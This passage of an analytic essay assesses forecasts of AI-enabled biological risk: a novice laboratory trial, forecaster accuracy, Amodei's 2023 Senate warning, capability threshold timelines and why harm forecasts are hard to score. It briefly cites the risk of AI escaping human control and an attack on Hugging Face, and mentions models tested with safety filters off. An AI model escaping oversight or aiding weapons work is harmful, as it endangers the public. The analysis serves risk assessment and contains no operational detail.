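| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group's forecasts were too high, as were those of the researchers who designed the trial.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that forecasting skill may have mattered more than subject knowledge, but doesn't think one noisy result can prove it. The virologists probably did poorly partly because work they do every week no longer seems hard to them. They may also have been remembering students who could ask a supervisor for help, which Active Site's novices couldn't. Superforecasters have no such memories and tend to start from the rate at which people succeed at long, unfamiliar projects, which is low.

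The virologists badly overestimated how often novices would succeed, but they were closer than the superforecasters on AI's relative effect. Their medians in the table imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. In percentage points, the superforecasters were slightly closer, predicting a gain of 8 against the virologists' 10. The superforecasters were therefore more accurate overall mainly because they knew that laboratory work is hard for beginners, and the trial is poor evidence that they understand AI better than virologists do.

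The superforecasters' lead over the experts is statistically uncertain. The difference between superforecasters and the two expert groups combined was not significant for either half of the trial. In more than 75% of the institute's repeated resamples of its data, superforecasters had the lowest median forecasts, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, so this order is likely but not certain.

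Superforecasters were among the worst groups in Todd's review and the best one here. They expect less change than other people do, and I suspect this explains both results, since it makes them more accurate when little changes and less accurate when a lot does. We therefore can't judge from their record whether to trust them on epidemics unless we already know how much will change.

### What the trial did to estimates of an outbreak

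Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

That is a small change for people who had expected about five times as many successes in the AI group, but it is defensible. The outbreak question also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about either. The trial also used models from 2025, while the question is about 2028.

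The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, started with a somewhat lower median risk estimate of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10%. I would give this little weight because their first estimates were widely spread, with a quarter at 0.01% or below and a quarter at 0.725% or above. Accurately predicting how many novices finish a task also doesn't show that someone can predict how many people want to start an epidemic.

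Repeating the trial in 2030 would test another of the forecasters' predictions, a median forecast that 11% of novices with AI would succeed. The true figure will be far higher if they are underestimating AI, as others did in mathematics, but 11% could be about right, or even too high, if hands-on skill is the real obstacle.

### Amodei's warning to the Senate

Some warnings cannot be scored because nothing that happens later could show them to be wrong. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* includes a remark by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, that humanity has "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines.

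Dario Amodei gave his best-known warning about biology in written evidence to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said that some steps in using biology to cause harm needed knowledge that people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks, and that models of the time could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". He said that extrapolating to the systems expected "in 2-3 years" suggested "a substantial risk" that, unless suitable safeguards were in place, AI could supply "all the missing pieces". He warned that many more kinds of people might then be technically able to carry out a large attack.

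The warning was soon repeated without its condition. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Amodei left it out when he spoke at the hearing, though he did mention that Anthropic had added protections to its own models. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported a fear that AI could be used to create bioweapons "in as little as two years". Amodei didn't write that an attack would happen by 2025, though some people may remember the warning that way.

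The two to three years ran from July 2025 to July 2026, so some parts can now be judged:

- The general premise was right. Amodei expected AI to become much better at science and engineering, and it did.
- The claim about knowledge was at least close. Models had beaten most expert virologists at troubleshooting by early 2025, and in June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons. Whether that amounts to "all the missing pieces" is unclear, since nobody has published a list of the pieces.
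- The claim about a wider range of actors has little support so far. Active Site's novices used models from the start of the window with the safety filters off, and AI gave them no clear advantage in completing the core tasks. Nobody has published a comparable trial of the models from the end of the window.

Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" but gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his warning. If he meant 20%, he could be right whether or not the ability arrived.

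Amodei's method was also looser than the phrase "a straightforward extrapolation" suggests. He told the senators that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 5.7-fold to 20-fold a year, which is 32-fold over two years at the slow rate and 8,000-fold over three years at the fast rate. No known formula converts either number into steps of biological work. Amodei relied on expert judgement about where the trend would lead, and that judgement seems to have been fairly accurate about models' knowledge.

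The condition makes Amodei's forecast harder to assess. He warned about what would happen without guardrails, but developers added them to the models they host, so for those models that situation never fully arose. Researchers can still test his claim about what models can do by switching the filters off, or by using downloadable models, on which nobody can enforce a filter. But a lack of attacks by people using filtered models doesn't show whether he was right, because both he and someone who disagreed with him would have predicted it.

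Amodei gave no date for the risk of losing control of AI. He classed it as a long-term risk and said only that control might get harder as systems gained autonomy. The attack on Hugging Face about three years later fits this, but the statement was so vague that some later event was likely to fit it.

### A timeline of biological thresholds

Forecasting AI Futures' 2025 blog post *AI and Biological Risk* gave more precise dates, with a median for each of four levels of help. The last column shows how each forecast looks in December 2026.

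| AI can help | Median date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with known weapons | Already, by 2025 | OpenAI had said that o3 could help experts with planning |
| Novices with known weapons | Late 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule this out in May 2025, and judged it true of a model in June 2026 |
| Experts with novel weapons | Late 2026 | Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold |
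| Novices with novel weapons | Early 2028 | Not yet due |

The event forecast in the second row could count as early, late or unresolved. If a precautionary decision is enough, it happened about half a year before the forecast date. If the company has to conclude that a model has the ability, it happened about half a year after. If novices have to do better in a laboratory, there is no good evidence that it has happened. In the post, "novices" are people with something like an undergraduate science degree, which is more scientific training than many trial participants have.

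Forecasters at the time seem to have noticed the ambiguity. The post cites a forecasting platform that gave only a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 model before the end of 2025, although the company had already released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard. Presumably they thought applying the standard as a precaution didn't count as announcing an ASL-3 model.

The post based its third date on METR's time horizons and the assumption that a model that could reliably do eight-hour tasks could probably help experts with new research. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, and horizons were doubling about every four months, so the 50% horizon would reach eight hours around April 2026. The 80% horizon was usually about a quarter as long, so it would need two more doublings and reach eight hours by December.

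The first step came true about two months early, with Opus 4.6. The second relied on a ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons that didn't hold, since that model's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. The post also notes that software tasks are at best a very weak proxy for biological ability. Even if the 80% horizon reached eight hours on schedule, that would confirm only the software forecast.

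The third date is still a few weeks away. If Anthropic or OpenAI announces in January that its threshold has been crossed, it would be unreasonable to call the forecast a failure, or to call it a success without checking how the threshold was worded at the time. Anthropic has reworded its novel-weapons threshold since the post appeared.

### Why harm is so hard to score

The epidemic estimates made in 2025 are for 2028, so even the earliest can't be checked yet. Others will take decades to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050 at 62%. Unless such an event happens sooner, that question will stay open until 2051.

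The record so far does not show whether forecasts of harm are too low or too high. Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, but they expected too much from AI in the laboratory trial, which tested a step between ability and harm. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Still, a single trial of 2025 models is weak evidence that forecasts of harm are too high.

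The lack of a catastrophe so far does not refute these forecasts, because a few years without one are likely even at an annual risk of 1%. It does not prove that one is coming, either. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It also points out that analysts have not thought of many of the possible disasters, so nobody has assigned those a probability. That is a good reason to keep looking for new scenarios, but it does not show how likely a particular one is.

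Failed attempts would be much more informative than the absence of epidemics. If one attempt in twenty starts an epidemic, a 1% annual risk of an epidemic implies an attempt about every five years, and a 0.1% risk implies one about every fifty. The table shows how much forecasters could learn from ten uneventful years.

| Ten years without | If the annual risk is 1% | If the annual risk is 0.1% |
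|---|---|---|
| An epidemic | 90% likely | 99% likely |
| Any attempt | 14% likely | 82% likely |

Someone who began by thinking the two risk estimates equally plausible would barely change their view after ten years without an epidemic, but should favour the lower estimate by about six to one after ten years without an attempt. Counting attempts is informative only if they become known, and governments have reasons to keep foiled plots secret. Governments could still publish a yearly count without details, which would do more to test these forecasts than another survey.

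Once everyone adopts safeguards, forecasters' scores cannot show how much the safeguards reduced the risk, however long we wait. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk at 5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them, while another puts it at 0.5% in both cases. If everyone adopts the safeguards, both forecasters predict a 0.5% risk and will always have identical scores, even though they disagree about whether the safeguards were worth adopting.

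When a predicted harm doesn't occur, safeguards may have prevented it or the forecast may have been wrong. Telling which requires looking at cases without safeguards. Tests with the filters off can show what a model is able to do. For actual misuse, investigators could compare what people try on hosted models with what they do on downloadable ones, though they can see much less of the latter. Forecasters could also say in advance what evidence a working safeguard should leave, such as a certain number of blocked requests that specialists judge to be serious. If no such requests appeared, that would weaken the claim that safeguards prevented the harm.

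### Predictions that are waiting for an event

Another approach is to predict what a disaster would look like instead of how likely it is. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (15 October 2026), by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and others, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. It also examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack.

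The predictions were written down and dated in advance, so nobody can claim afterwards to have expected whatever happened. This matters because almost every cause looks obvious after a disaster. The list could also be useful beforehand, because a company or government that finds one of the predicted mistakes plausible can try to correct it.

The predictions have the same weakness as Amodei's warning. They are conditional, so nobody can score them unless such an attack happens, and they don't establish how likely one is. If one happens, all nine will be scored on that single event. Getting eight right would be impressive, but much less so than getting eight right about eight separate attacks, because one fact about the attackers could decide several of the answers at once.

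The first AI-assisted attack may be a cyberattack, because people break into computers far more often than they try to make biological weapons. The Belfer Center's predictions could then prove very accurate while the biological forecasts remained untested. Investigators would also first have to establish that AI helped, and for that they would need the attackers' conversations with the model. A company can keep those conversations if it hosts the model, but it will probably never see them if the attackers ran a downloaded copy.
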